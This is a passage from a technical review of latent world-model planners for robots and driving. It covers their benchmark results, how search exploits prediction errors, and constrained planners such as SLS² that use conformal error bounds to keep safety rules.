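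Zhou's team reported a 90 per cent success rate for DINO-WM on Push-T, but *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reported 84 per cent and Terver's team got 66 per cent. Terver's team averaged over three training runs and the last ten rounds of training in each, because success varied widely from one round to the next. Anyone measuring a violation rate would need to average in the same way, since a model that looks safe at one point in training may not be safe a little later.

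The Metaworld task with a wall comes closest to testing obstacle avoidance. The wall lowered the best model's success from 58 to 42 per cent, but Terver and colleagues counted arrivals, not contacts with the wall. They mention that the planning cost could depend on every predicted state instead of only the last. A guardrail cost would need this, but they did not try it.

### Planners that choose their own sub-goals

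V-JEPA 2-AC needed people to supply sub-goal images for pick-and-place. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second predictor that jumps over many steps at once. The system, HWM, also has an action encoder, which compresses a series of ordinary movements into a "macro-action" of four numbers. On the robot it plans as follows:

1. The high-level planner searches for two macro-actions whose final predicted state is close to the goal image.
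2. The first state on that path becomes the sub-goal.
3. The low-level planner searches for two ordinary actions that bring the arm close to the sub-goal.
4. The arm executes one action, and both levels plan again.

The team tested HWM on a real Franka arm, using V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder and a single goal image, in 50 pick-and-place trials per object and 35 drawer trials.

| Planner | Sub-goals | Cup | Box | Drawer |
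|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | none | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HWM | chosen by the planner | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | supplied by people | 80% | 80% | not reported |
| HWM | supplied by people | 80% | 80% | not reported |

V-JEPA 2-AC went from 0 to 80 per cent when people gave it one image of the grasp, so its predictions were already good enough and the failure came from its search. HWM achieved most of that gain without this help. The 50 trials per object were 10 arrangements repeated five times, and the repeats usually had the same outcome, so the trials are closer to 10 independent tests than to 50. A difference of 60 or 70 percentage points is still hard to attribute to chance.

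HWM also held up better than single-level planners as tasks got longer. On Push-T, with the goal 75 time steps away, adding the second level raised DINO-WM's success from 17 to 61 per cent. In the longest mazes, it raised PLDM's from 44 to 83 per cent, though an appendix gives 63 per cent for the single-level PLDM planner on the same mazes, which would cut the gain from 39 points to 20. The team attributes the improvement partly to smaller prediction errors over longer periods. On robot recordings, the step-by-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds a single long-range prediction was more accurate because it had fewer chances to go wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the same two-level scheme to LeWM.

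Long jumps are a problem for guardrails because a single jump can cover two seconds, and the model predicts only where it ends. The arm could hit a person's hand in between, and no cost computed from the high-level states would reflect it. The low-level planner does predict intermediate states, but only two actions ahead, so it might stop the arm in time but couldn't choose a better route from the start.

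In HWM, a person supplies the final image, but at each moment the arm moves towards a sub-goal that a learned model produced. HWM therefore also removes whatever protection came from having people choose the sub-goals.

### Separate latent spaces for each level

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level of its planner a separate encoder and latent space. The lowest level is a LeWM. Each higher level takes its input from the level below and predicts in steps twice as long as that level's. The top level plans towards the goal image. Each lower level plans towards a sub-goal set by the level above, and the distance to that sub-goal is measured in the higher level's latent space. The paper is from AMI Labs, and its co-authors include LeCun and Michael Rabbat.

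The largest gain came in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. LeWM alone reached the goal in 18 per cent of trials, while planners with two, three and four levels reached it in 39, 73 and 63 per cent. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of a three-level H-JEPA on the same 50 tasks, with success rates of 68, 80 and 68 per cent. More levels didn't help everywhere. The three-level planner did poorly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

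One experiment is directly relevant to the idea of a fixed cost function. The team kept a single-level planner and changed only the latent space in which the planner measured squared distance to the goal image. Success was 31 per cent with the second level's space, compared with 18 per cent for LeWM. A designer can fix the distance formula, but the encoder determines which outcomes count as close to the goal.

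The team also checked what information each level keeps. In one simulation, a second object moves smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. Small networks trained to read positions from the latent states found the agent at every level, but recovered the other object less and less accurately at higher levels. Since the object is unpredictable over long periods, the higher encoders learned to leave it out. This helps an agent that only has to navigate, but a child running around a workshop is just as hard to predict, and a high-level guardrail can't protect someone the high-level state omits. This is a problem for LeCun's design, because he calls for guardrails at every level of planning in his slides. The effect was weak in the two object-moving simulations, so it may matter less for robot arms.

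The team saw a related failure when it trained on Droid, a dataset of real recordings in which every clip shows a different room. The encoder kept information about the room but not the robot arm, and planning failed completely. The team solved this by adding a loss that requires the model to infer which action the robot took between two successive latent states. This loss makes the encoder keep information about whatever the robot's actions change, but it doesn't similarly encourage the encoder to keep information about a bystander, who moves independently of the robot.

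With this correction, planning at two levels followed the human operator's recorded path more closely than planning at one level, and it used less computation. The test was offline, and Zhang and colleagues name control of a physical robot as a next step, so the real-robot evidence for hierarchical planning comes from HWM.

### Costs given at planning time and values learned from reward

All the planners above receive their goal when planning starts. Two older lines of world models, Dreamer and TD-MPC, instead learn what to pursue from reward, a number the environment returns during training.

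Dreamer trains a policy inside its world model, which generates sequences of states and predicts their rewards. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and that an earlier version learned on a real robot. After training, the policy chooses actions without the world model.

TD-MPC2 does plan when it acts. It gives a sequence of h actions the score

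r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹r̂ₕ + γʰV̂(zₕ)

where each r̂ is a predicted reward, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and V̂ is a learned value, an estimate of all the reward that will follow the last predicted state. Neural networks produce both the rewards and the value.

This difference matters for LeCun's claim because he wants to avoid making obedience to a rule depend on training. If designers want a goal-image planner to keep away from a stove, they can add a term to its cost function, and the next search will use it without any retraining. With Dreamer, they have to put the rule into the reward and train again, and the policy then follows the rule only as well as it learned to.

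Designers could add a guardrail to TD-MPC2 at planning time, but the learned value may conflict with it. Suppose the agent learned that a doorway is valuable because a shortcut lies behind it, and the designers later forbid the shortcut. The agent still heads for the doorway because its learned value is high, and the guardrail stops it there. The agent breaks no rule but fails its task. If the guardrail is only a weighted penalty, a high enough value can outweigh it.

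Reward also influences what a model represents. Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 without reward and used them to plan towards goal images. TD-MPC2 failed every trial in the four tasks for which the paper reports success rates, which the team attributes to poor latent states. DreamerV3 scored 100 per cent in the maze and wall tasks but 30 per cent on Push-T. Neither system was designed for such use, so these results can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest, though, that a model shaped by reward may fail to represent things that didn't affect the reward, which could include whatever a later safety rule is about.

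A learned value is useful because it gives the planner some information about what happens beyond its horizon. LeCun's 2022 architecture includes a trainable critic for the same reason. HWM and H-JEPA look further ahead using learned sub-goals instead of a value. With either method, part of the agent's objective is learned rather than written by people.

### A driving test with safety in the score

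Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, adapted these planners to driving and reported a score that includes safety. Their planner's goal is the camera image from the end of a recorded drive. It predicts the outcome of each trajectory on a fixed list and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal image. The goals were 20 metres away on average, and with the full list of 8,192 trajectories, the chosen one ended 2.8 metres from the right place.

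The benchmark multiplies a measure of driving quality by several safety terms, so a serious violation can reduce a scene's score to zero. With 256 candidate trajectories, the safety terms lowered the planner's score by 20 per cent, from 84.1 to 67.3. With 8,192 candidates, they lowered it by 16 per cent, from 86.5 to 72.9. The larger search did no harm here, though the planner could only choose from a list of ordinary driving trajectories and couldn't generate unusual ones.

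These averages can't be converted into a violation rate. The planner's cost function contained no safety term, which Zhu and colleagues give as their reason for also reporting the score without its safety terms. The study therefore provides a baseline for a guardrail experiment in which the same planner drives the same scenes with a collision cost added.

The results in the following table come from different tasks and can't rank the systems against each other.

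| System | Cost optimised | Who supplies it | Horizon | Environment | Best result | Safety cost or violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Distance to goal image | People, including sub-goals | 1 action | Real Franka arm | 80% pick-and-place, cup | None |
| DINO-WM | Squared distance to goal image | People | 25 time steps on Push-T | Six simulations | 98% maze, 90% Push-T | None |
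| PLDM | Distance to goal image | People | 150 to 250 time steps | Simulated mazes | 100% short, 44% long | None |
| JEPA-WM | Squared distance to goal image, plus robot position in some tasks | People | Several steps | Simulations, recorded arm videos | 84% maze | None |
| LeWM | Squared distance to goal image | People | Several steps | Four simulations | 18% higher success than PLDM on Push-T | None |
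| HWM | Distance to goal image, then to sub-goal | People supply the goal, a learned model the sub-goals | 2 macro-actions and 2 actions on the robot | Real Franka arm, Push-T, mazes | 70% pick-and-place, cup | None |
| H-JEPA | Squared distance to goal image, then to sub-goals | People supply the goal, learned models the sub-goals | Up to 4 levels, with steps doubling in length | Four simulations, recorded arm videos | 73% four-legged robot maze | None |
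| AD-E2E-JEPA | Squared distance to future camera image | A recorded drive | 8 frames | Recorded driving scenes | 72.9 points with safety terms | No safety cost, but safety terms in the score |
| TD-MPC2 | Predicted reward plus learned value | A reward function, through training | A few steps plus the value | Simulations | 0% in the test without reward | None in that test |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, during training only | A reward function, through training | No planning in normal use | Simulations | 100% maze in the test without reward | None in that test |

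## Does a plan with a low predicted cost do what the model predicts?

The planners described so far choose actions by their predicted cost, and most of their published results are success rates. A success rate doesn't show whether a plan did what the model predicted, because a planner that replans can recover from a wrong prediction. Several teams have since executed individual plans in simulators and found that the outcomes often differ from the predictions. On some tasks, a longer search makes the difference larger.

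### Why search finds a model's errors

A plan's predicted cost is its true cost minus the model's optimism about it:

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

Suppose a planner compares one good plan, with a true cost of 2, to 1,000 bad plans, each with a true cost of 10. The model predicts the good plan's cost correctly and is off by less than 1 on 999 of the bad plans, but it underestimates the cost of the last one by 9. That plan has the lowest predicted cost, 1, so the planner executes it. The planner has picked the plan with the largest prediction error, even though the model is accurate on average.

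CEM can make this worse because it resamples around the plans with the lowest predicted cost. If a misjudged plan is among them, the next round of samples shifts towards it. Planners that follow the slope of the predicted cost have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues point out that one part of this slope lowers the true cost and another raises the optimism, and the planner follows both.

They measured the effect on H-JEPA's planner at 720 moments in the simulated maze with the four-legged robot. The first 10 search steps reduced the error of the executed plans from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the error was 23.4, and the amount by which the model underestimated it had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, so most of the search had lowered the predicted error without lowering the actual error.

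### Plans that work only in the model

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, the paper calls the plan genuine if it does so when executed and adversarial if it does not.

Tian's team tested released versions of DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. In each of 30 iterations, CEM sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. Most experiments execute only the final plan, but the team executed the plan from every iteration, always from the same starting state, to see when the search found a working plan and whether it kept it.

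In DINO-WM's Wall task, the agent must go through a door into another room. The plan succeeded on 56 per cent of problems after 11 search iterations but on only 39 per cent after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success to 28 per cent. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

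The paper's main measure is the adversarial rate, the share of problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of those 122 (52 per cent). The table gives the rate for all 13 combinations of model, task and planner. MPPI is a sampling method like CEM that averages all its samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The last two columns show the final plan's success without replanning, first for the planner alone and then with the proposed repair.

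| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
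| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent, so adversarial plans are common but not inevitable.

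Clipping every action to the range found in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the rate stayed at 16 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the actions had been out of range. The search had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. A limit on single actions, such as V-JEPA 2-AC's cap on the size of each movement, cannot exclude such sequences.

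Another remedy is a novelty score, which flags predictions unlike the training data. But the search selects predicted states that resemble the goal, so they look realistic whether or not the plan works. Tian's team measured how often a score ranks a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. The distance to the nearest training example got 47 per cent on Wall and 46 per cent on Cube, and the best score based on predictions got 56 per cent on Wall and 63 per cent on Cube.

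### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, infers the actions from the predicted states and compares them with the planned ones. The three world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many blocks lead from one state to the same next state. Moving right twice and left once, for example, ends in the same place as moving right once. Two successive states therefore reveal only the sum of the actions between them. The team trained a small network to infer this sum and added a penalty to the planner's cost:

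total cost = predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between the planned sum and the inferred sum. The planner rescales the weight λ at every iteration so that the penalty has a similar influence whatever the units. If a plan includes a large movement but its predicted states show a small one, the plan's cost goes up.

On Wall, the check cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52 to 10 per cent and nearly doubled its success. It added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time on the tasks where the team timed it. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave 56 per cent success on Wall and 68 per cent on Cube, compared with 76 and 79 per cent with the check. Where the adversarial rate was already low, the check brought no significant gain, and success fell in five of the six cases. The team recommends leaving those planners as they are.

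An unusual labelling error in the released training data caused the Wall result. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, success rose to 82 per cent without the check, and the adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent.

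The most dramatic result in the paper thus comes mostly from a data error, and four of the seven vulnerable combinations involve Wall. The other three involve LeWM on Cube and Reacher, where the team reports no labelling error. The Wall case is still a safety concern because the model's validation loss, the standard check on a trained model, was normal despite an error that CEM exploited within 30 iterations.

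### Does replanning correct the errors?

Robots usually observe their surroundings again before finishing a long plan, and can then replan. On Wall, these failures therefore largely don't matter in practice. The released settings stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and a second plan brought CEM's success to 88 per cent, compared with 89 per cent with the check. On Cube, however, replanning raised success only from 64 to 70 per cent, and adding the check raised it to 81 per cent.

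Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much of this success comes from choosing the right plan. They executed the candidate plans from JEPA-WM and DINO-WM searches in 144 episodes per task. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM reached the goal in 77 per cent of episodes with a single plan and in 91 per cent with replanning. In the last round of a single search, the plan with the best score succeeded 76 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen one 77 per cent. Scoring had narrowed the search to mostly successful plans, but it didn't distinguish the better ones among them. With a much smaller search, 90 per cent of the final rounds contained a successful plan, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 56 per cent of episodes.

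Zhang and Li also found that more search can help a great deal. Moving from the small search to the full one raised JEPA-WM's single-plan success on Push-T from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent, and DINO-WM's on Wall from 16 to 65 per cent. Their copy of DINO-WM came from the JEPA-WM release rather than the original one, so the damage that Tian's team saw may depend on the particular trained model. Zhang and Li compared only two search sizes, so they would have missed a peak in success between the two.

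Replanning can't help if the agent keeps making the same mistake. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied planners that push blocks, in 15 settings with different block shapes and visual changes. In 12 of them, at least 96 per cent of failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the model kept predicting progress. The planner started each search from its previous plan, so when the scene hadn't changed, it produced nearly the same plan again. CEM samples new plans every time, but in the three settings for which the team reports its results, the block still didn't move in 90 to 99 per cent of failures.

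Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the planner's own past attempts and gave it a memory of its prediction errors in the current episode. With T-shaped blocks, the success rate rose from 53 to 79 per cent. New observations helped most here when the model also used them to correct its predictions.

Replanning also affects which predicted state the cost should score. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom by scoring the predicted state at the end of the executed part of the plan instead of the one at the end of the horizon. A guardrail cost that covers every predicted state would already include the states in the executed part.

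### Should the model only rank proposals?

If long searches find the model's errors, a designer could let another system suggest plans and use the world model only to choose among them. In CriticJEPA, Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded movements to propose actions for a given state and goal, and left H-JEPA's world model unchanged. They tested this by executing eight candidate plans from each of three sources at 300 saved moments in the maze. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the model put the plans in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

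| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Model picked the best of eight | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Trained proposer | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |

Random choice would pick the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time. The model ranked recorded actions fairly well but was useless for ranking the results of its own search.

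Choosing among proposals raised success in the maze from 68 to 79 per cent. Five short search steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposals, raised it to 89 per cent and used a twenty-sixth of H-JEPA's computation. In a test on one of the models, choosing among proposals without search steps also cut the share of sub-goals inside walls from 2.31 to 0.31 per cent.

These are large gains, although a rank correlation of 0.28 is still weak. They also weaken LeCun's argument, because on Cube and in a four-room maze a single proposal succeeded every time without any ranking. The behaviour there came from the trained proposer rather than from planning against a cost. A guardrail could still reject bad proposals, but the proposer would also have to offer a safe one, and a network trained on recordings made without the rule may not do so.

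### Does latent distance match physical distance?

Even a perfect prediction is of little use if the cost function scores it wrongly. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of images to check whether those that differ more in physical state, such as an object's position and angle, are also further apart in latent space. The table shows the rank correlation between the two distances.

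| Task | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 |

On Cube, LeWM's latent distance was unrelated to how far the cube was from its target position. Small networks could still read most of the physical state accurately from the latent states of both models, so the information was present but hardly affected the distance. Suppose one number in the latent vector encodes the cube's position and varies only between 0 and 0.01, while the others vary between 0 and 1. A trained network can scale that number up, but the distance formula uses it unscaled.

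Hu and colleagues added a training loss that makes LeWM's latent distances follow physical distances. Success rose on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of their two search methods. Training LeWM only to make the physical state easier to read helped less consistently. Both kinds of training need the true state from a simulator. A good match between latent and physical distances isn't enough by itself. On Push-T, DINO-WM's distances matched much better than LeWM's, but DINO-WM succeeded less often.

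*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) compared the planner's cost with the simulator's. In 30 scenes with 64 action sequences each, the rank correlation between the two was −0.02 for LeWM and 0.84 for a modified model. The improvement came from an action-inference loss like the one H-JEPA needed on the Droid recordings.

Zhang and Li separated the predictor's errors from those of the distance measure by replacing each predicted final state with the encoding of the state the plan actually reached, then ranking the plans again. They measured how far the top-ranked plan fell short of the best available plan, as a percentage of the average shortfall of a randomly picked plan. On PointMaze, this ratio fell from 61 to 6 per cent, so the predictor had caused most of the shortfall. On Push-T, it fell only from 58 to 53 per cent, so most of the shortfall would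 have remained even with perfect predictions.

A planner can also get stuck because its cost is a poor measure of progress toward the goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves with a constructed example that scoring plans by distance to the goal can leave a planner stuck even when its predictions are perfect. In a maze, Lee's team found cases where the agent stopped even though the model predicted the cost of staying put almost exactly. Simple moves would have brought the agent closer to the goal, but in nearly all these cases none of them lowered the latent cost.

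### Why the worst-predicted action matters

Theory supports the experiments on one point: a planner's results depend on the model's worst errors as well as its average ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derived a limit on planning regret, which they define as the difference in the probability of reaching the goal between the best possible actions and the chosen ones. For a plan of n steps,

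regret ≤ 2nc × √(maxₐ R(a))

where R(a) is the trained model's error for action a, maxₐ takes the largest such error over all actions, and c is a constant that depends on how often different states occur. The limit grows in proportion to the planning horizon. The proof assumes an environment without randomness, a training loss chosen to make the analysis easier, and actions that are equally likely, on average, to lead to the possible goals.

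A simpler argument shows where the maximum comes from. Suppose that the predicted and true costs differ by at most δ for every plan. Let p be the plan that the planner chooses and b the best one. Then

true(p) ≤ predicted(p) + δ ≤ predicted(b) + δ ≤ true(b) + 2δ

The middle step holds because the planner chose p over b. The first step has to hold for whichever plan the planner chooses, so δ must be at least as large as the error on the worst-predicted plan. If the error is 0.01 on 999 plans and 10 on one, the average error is about 0.02, but δ must be at least 10. A planner may do much better than these upper bounds guarantee, but a low average error on recorded data can't provide that guarantee.

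Recorded data also leave out many actions. *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a recording shows only one action at each moment. If a driver always brakes at a certain corner, the data don't show what happens when the car accelerates there. A planner compares the predicted results of different actions, but a model can fit every recording and still be wrong about the actions that were not recorded.

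Wu and colleagues addressed this by resetting a simulator to the same state and trying two different actions. They trained LeWM to predict the difference between the two outcomes, which raised its planning success by up to 14 per cent. In a test world where the effects of actions changed between hidden zones, 1,024 such pairs helped more than an extra 1.2 million steps of ordinary data did. But a real robot can't return to exactly the same state, and nobody would try the harmful action next to a person.

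### What this implies for guardrail costs

None of these experiments included a guardrail cost, so its behaviour under search must be inferred. The inference is fairly direct, because a guardrail cost would use the same predicted states as the task cost. Where the quickest route is also harmful, a planner that minimises the task cost would tend to select plans whose harm the model fails to predict. As in the knife example, neither a larger weight on the guardrail cost nor a hard constraint would exclude those plans.

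Replanning would probably do less to prevent guardrail violations than to improve task success, because a later plan can't undo a violation. Each new plan also requires another search, which is another chance to select a plan whose cost the model predicts wrongly. The rise from 77 to 91 per cent on PointMaze is therefore not evidence of how many violations a replanning agent would commit.

A guardrail cost could still be more reliable than the distance to a goal image, because it only has to recognise bad plans, not rank similar ones, and designers can add a safety margin to absorb small errors. They could also train a network to read the positions of the arm and the hand from the latent state. Hu and colleagues' results support this approach, since the models they tested kept most of the physical state. But such readings can fail in unfamiliar conditions. For a model trained on ordinary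 images, the R² of a simple readout of the block's angle fell from 0.95 to 0.49 when Lee and colleagues coloured the block red.

The round-trip check might catch some harmful plans, but it compares a plan with the model's prediction, not with what happens in the world. If the model places the hand 10 cm from where it will be, the planned and predicted movements can agree perfectly while the arm still hits the hand.

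## What happens when a constraint is built into the planner?

Several teams have built safety rules into planners with learned world models and counted how often the agents still broke them. The oldest of this work comes from safe reinforcement learning, which usually asks an agent to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ b

The cost is the sum of the agent's rule violations, and b is the limit the designers set on it. Unless b is zero, this limit is weaker than a hard constraint, because an agent can keep its average cost within b and still sometimes break the rule.

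*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to Dreamer and cited LeCun's 2022 architecture as a forerunner. It added a network that predicts the cost of each state, and its agent plans with a constrained form of CEM. If enough of the sampled plans stay under the cost limit, the planner keeps the highest-reward plans among them. If too few do, it keeps the plans with the lowest cost, whatever their reward, so it still has plans to choose from when none satisfies the constraint.

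In Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards to avoid, SafeDreamer brought safety violations close to zero, even when the agent had only camera images. But the agent learned what to avoid by running into hazards in the simulator, and a robot near people can't learn that way. Planning was also slow, so Huang and colleagues offered a version that, like the original Dreamer, acts without planning.

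Later planners learn from recordings instead. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained a JEPA on Safety-Gymnasium data that included violations, plus a network that reads the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state. Write h for that distance minus a safety buffer. Every step of a plan must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ 0.95 × h(current state)

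so an agent one metre outside the buffer may come at most 5 cm closer in one step. CEM and MPPI can only score or discard the plans they happen to sample. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan and uses the slope of the constraint to move it towards safety. With equal computing time, it had fewer violations than CEM and MPPI, which drew 128 times as many samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

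The planner also reports whether its plan meets the constraint at every step, but only within the learned model. Younger acknowledges that the planner enforces safety in that model, not in the environment. Guaranteeing safety in the environment also requires a bound on the model's error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's errors on held-out data into an error bound with a stated probability. Suppose a model predicts where a gripper will be after its next movement, and engineers have 19 test movements that they kept out of training. They measure the prediction error for each and sort the errors. For a 90 per cent bound, they take the error with rank

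(19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18

If the 18th smallest error is 1.8 cm, then 1.8 cm is the bound. The next movement brings the number of errors to 20. If it is the same kind of movement as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90 per cent.

The method works for any model, because a bad model gets a wide bound. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the next case must come about in the same way as the test cases. It doesn't hold if engineers test slow movements and then let the robot move fast.

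Plans with several steps need more data. For a 90 per cent guarantee over ten steps, engineers can allow each step a 1 per cent chance of failure, since ten such chances add up to at most 10 per cent. The rank is now 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 errors. The engineers would need at least 99 test movements to get any bound.

### How SLS² plans

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a four-stage system that combines conformal prediction with a planner that allows for error.

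1. *World model.* The team trained a model in the style of LeWM on recorded images and actions. The latent state of an image has only 5 numbers for a two-joint arm and 12 for a cube-moving task. The planner's state also includes how much these numbers have changed since the previous image, which gives it information about speed.

2. *Classifier.* The team placed the simulated robot in many positions, labelled each as safe or unsafe with a known rule, and rendered an image of it. A small network learned to score the latent states of these images, with higher scores for safer states. For the cube task, this network is a single weighted sum of the 12 numbers. The team then used held-out unsafe images to choose a threshold η that few unsafe images exceed.

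3. *Error bounds.* The team compared the model's one-step predictions with what happened in recorded movements. Conformal prediction turned the errors into a region around each predicted state that should contain the true one. A second region covers 90 per cent of the recorded states, and plans must stay inside it so that the search doesn't wander into unfamiliar territory.

4. *Planning.* The planner chooses a sequence of actions together with corrections to apply if the robot drifts off course. It then computes a tube, the full range of states that the robot could reach given the error bounds. The tube tends to widen as errors add up, while the corrections hold it in.

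For each planned state zₖ, the classifier score c must satisfy

c(zₖ) ≥ η + τₖ

where τₖ is the most that the errors in the tube could lower the score. Suppose η is 0.3 and the errors could lower the score by 0.5 after five steps. The planner then rejects any plan whose fifth state scores below 0.8. This is a hard constraint with a safety margin, and the margin comes from measured errors instead of a designer's guess. SLS² replans after every action.

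### Results against planners without the margin

Nath and colleagues tested three rules in simulation, each with 35 random start and goal pairs. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to keep its second joint out of a range of about 25 degrees where the arm folds back on itself. In Cube, a robot arm that had grasped a cube had to keep its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to carry a sagging rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump.

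Without constraints, the planner broke the rule in every Reacher and Cube trial. In Cube, the arm tends to lift the cube higher than necessary. Both tasks are therefore proper tests of a guardrail, because a planner that optimizes only for the task breaks the rule.

| Planner | Reacher: violated | Reacher: reached goal | Cube: violated | Cube: reached goal | Rope: violated | Rope: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
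| SLS² | 0% | 100% | 6% | 97% | 0% | 89% |
| Hard constraint, no tube, must stay near recorded states | 0% | 97% | 69% | 86% | 31% | 92% |
| Hard constraint, no tube | 0% | 97% | 75% | 92% | 22% | 92% |
| Safety filter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 63% | 100% |
| Penalty for unfamiliar states | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 43% | 100% |
| No constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 46% | 100% |

SLS² is most informatively compared with the two planners that have the same model and classifier but no tube. In Cube, with a hard constraint on the predicted states alone, the arm still broke the rule in about 70 per cent of trials, and adding the tube cut that to 6 per cent. The model's predictions were accurate enough to reach the goal but not to keep the arm from breaking the rule. The tube added at most about 0.1 seconds to each planning step, which took 0.36 seconds in Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds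 in Rope.

Requiring plans to stay near recorded states helped much less, lowering violations slightly in Cube and raising them in Rope. The safety filter, which checks another planner's actions and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, matched SLS² in Reacher but failed in every Cube trial.

The penalty for unfamiliar states is the only pure weighted-sum design in the table, and it performed badly. But it penalises distance from a collection of recorded safe states, not entry into the forbidden region, so its poor results don't show that weighted guardrail costs can't work. SLS² uses such a cost in Reacher and Cube, where a weighted penalty on unsafe states shapes the rough plan from which its search starts. The planners without the tube start the same way, so in Cube a penalty and a hard constraint were not enough without the tube.

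With 35 trials per task, the violation rates are uncertain. Two violations in Cube are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 19 per cent, and zero violations with a rate of up to 10 per cent. These trials are enough to show that SLS² beats the alternatives in Cube, but far too few to show that a robot is safe to work near people.

The team also moved a real rope with two Kuka arms, planning from camera images alone. The arms stretched the rope or carried it forward to match a goal image. The planner had no obstacle to avoid and no safety constraint, so these trials are evidence about the world model, not the guardrail. The team did not add a constraint to Push-T, its hardest simulated task, either. The planner solved only 52 per cent of those problems even without one.

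### What the guarantee assumes

Nath and colleagues prove that the true latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with a probability the designers choose. The proof assumes that the model's errors during planning are exchangeable with its errors on the calibration data. There are three reasons to doubt this assumption.

The calibration data come from the expert recordings that the team used to train the models. The main text describes the calibration set as held out, but if the world model saw any of those movements in training, its errors on them would be too small, and so would the tube.

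The height limit also changes what the robot does. The recordings show an expert moving cubes without that limit, while SLS² has to keep the cube low. The planner therefore has to plan for situations that may be rare in the recordings.

The most serious reason is that search tends to find plans for which the model's predictions are wrong, whereas conformal prediction covers a typical plan. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) state in *JEPA-Shield* that their planner's guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once, and that it covers the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration plans. The threshold on SLS²'s classifier has the same weakness. It catches most unsafe images that a simulator generates at random, but a search may lead to different unsafe states.

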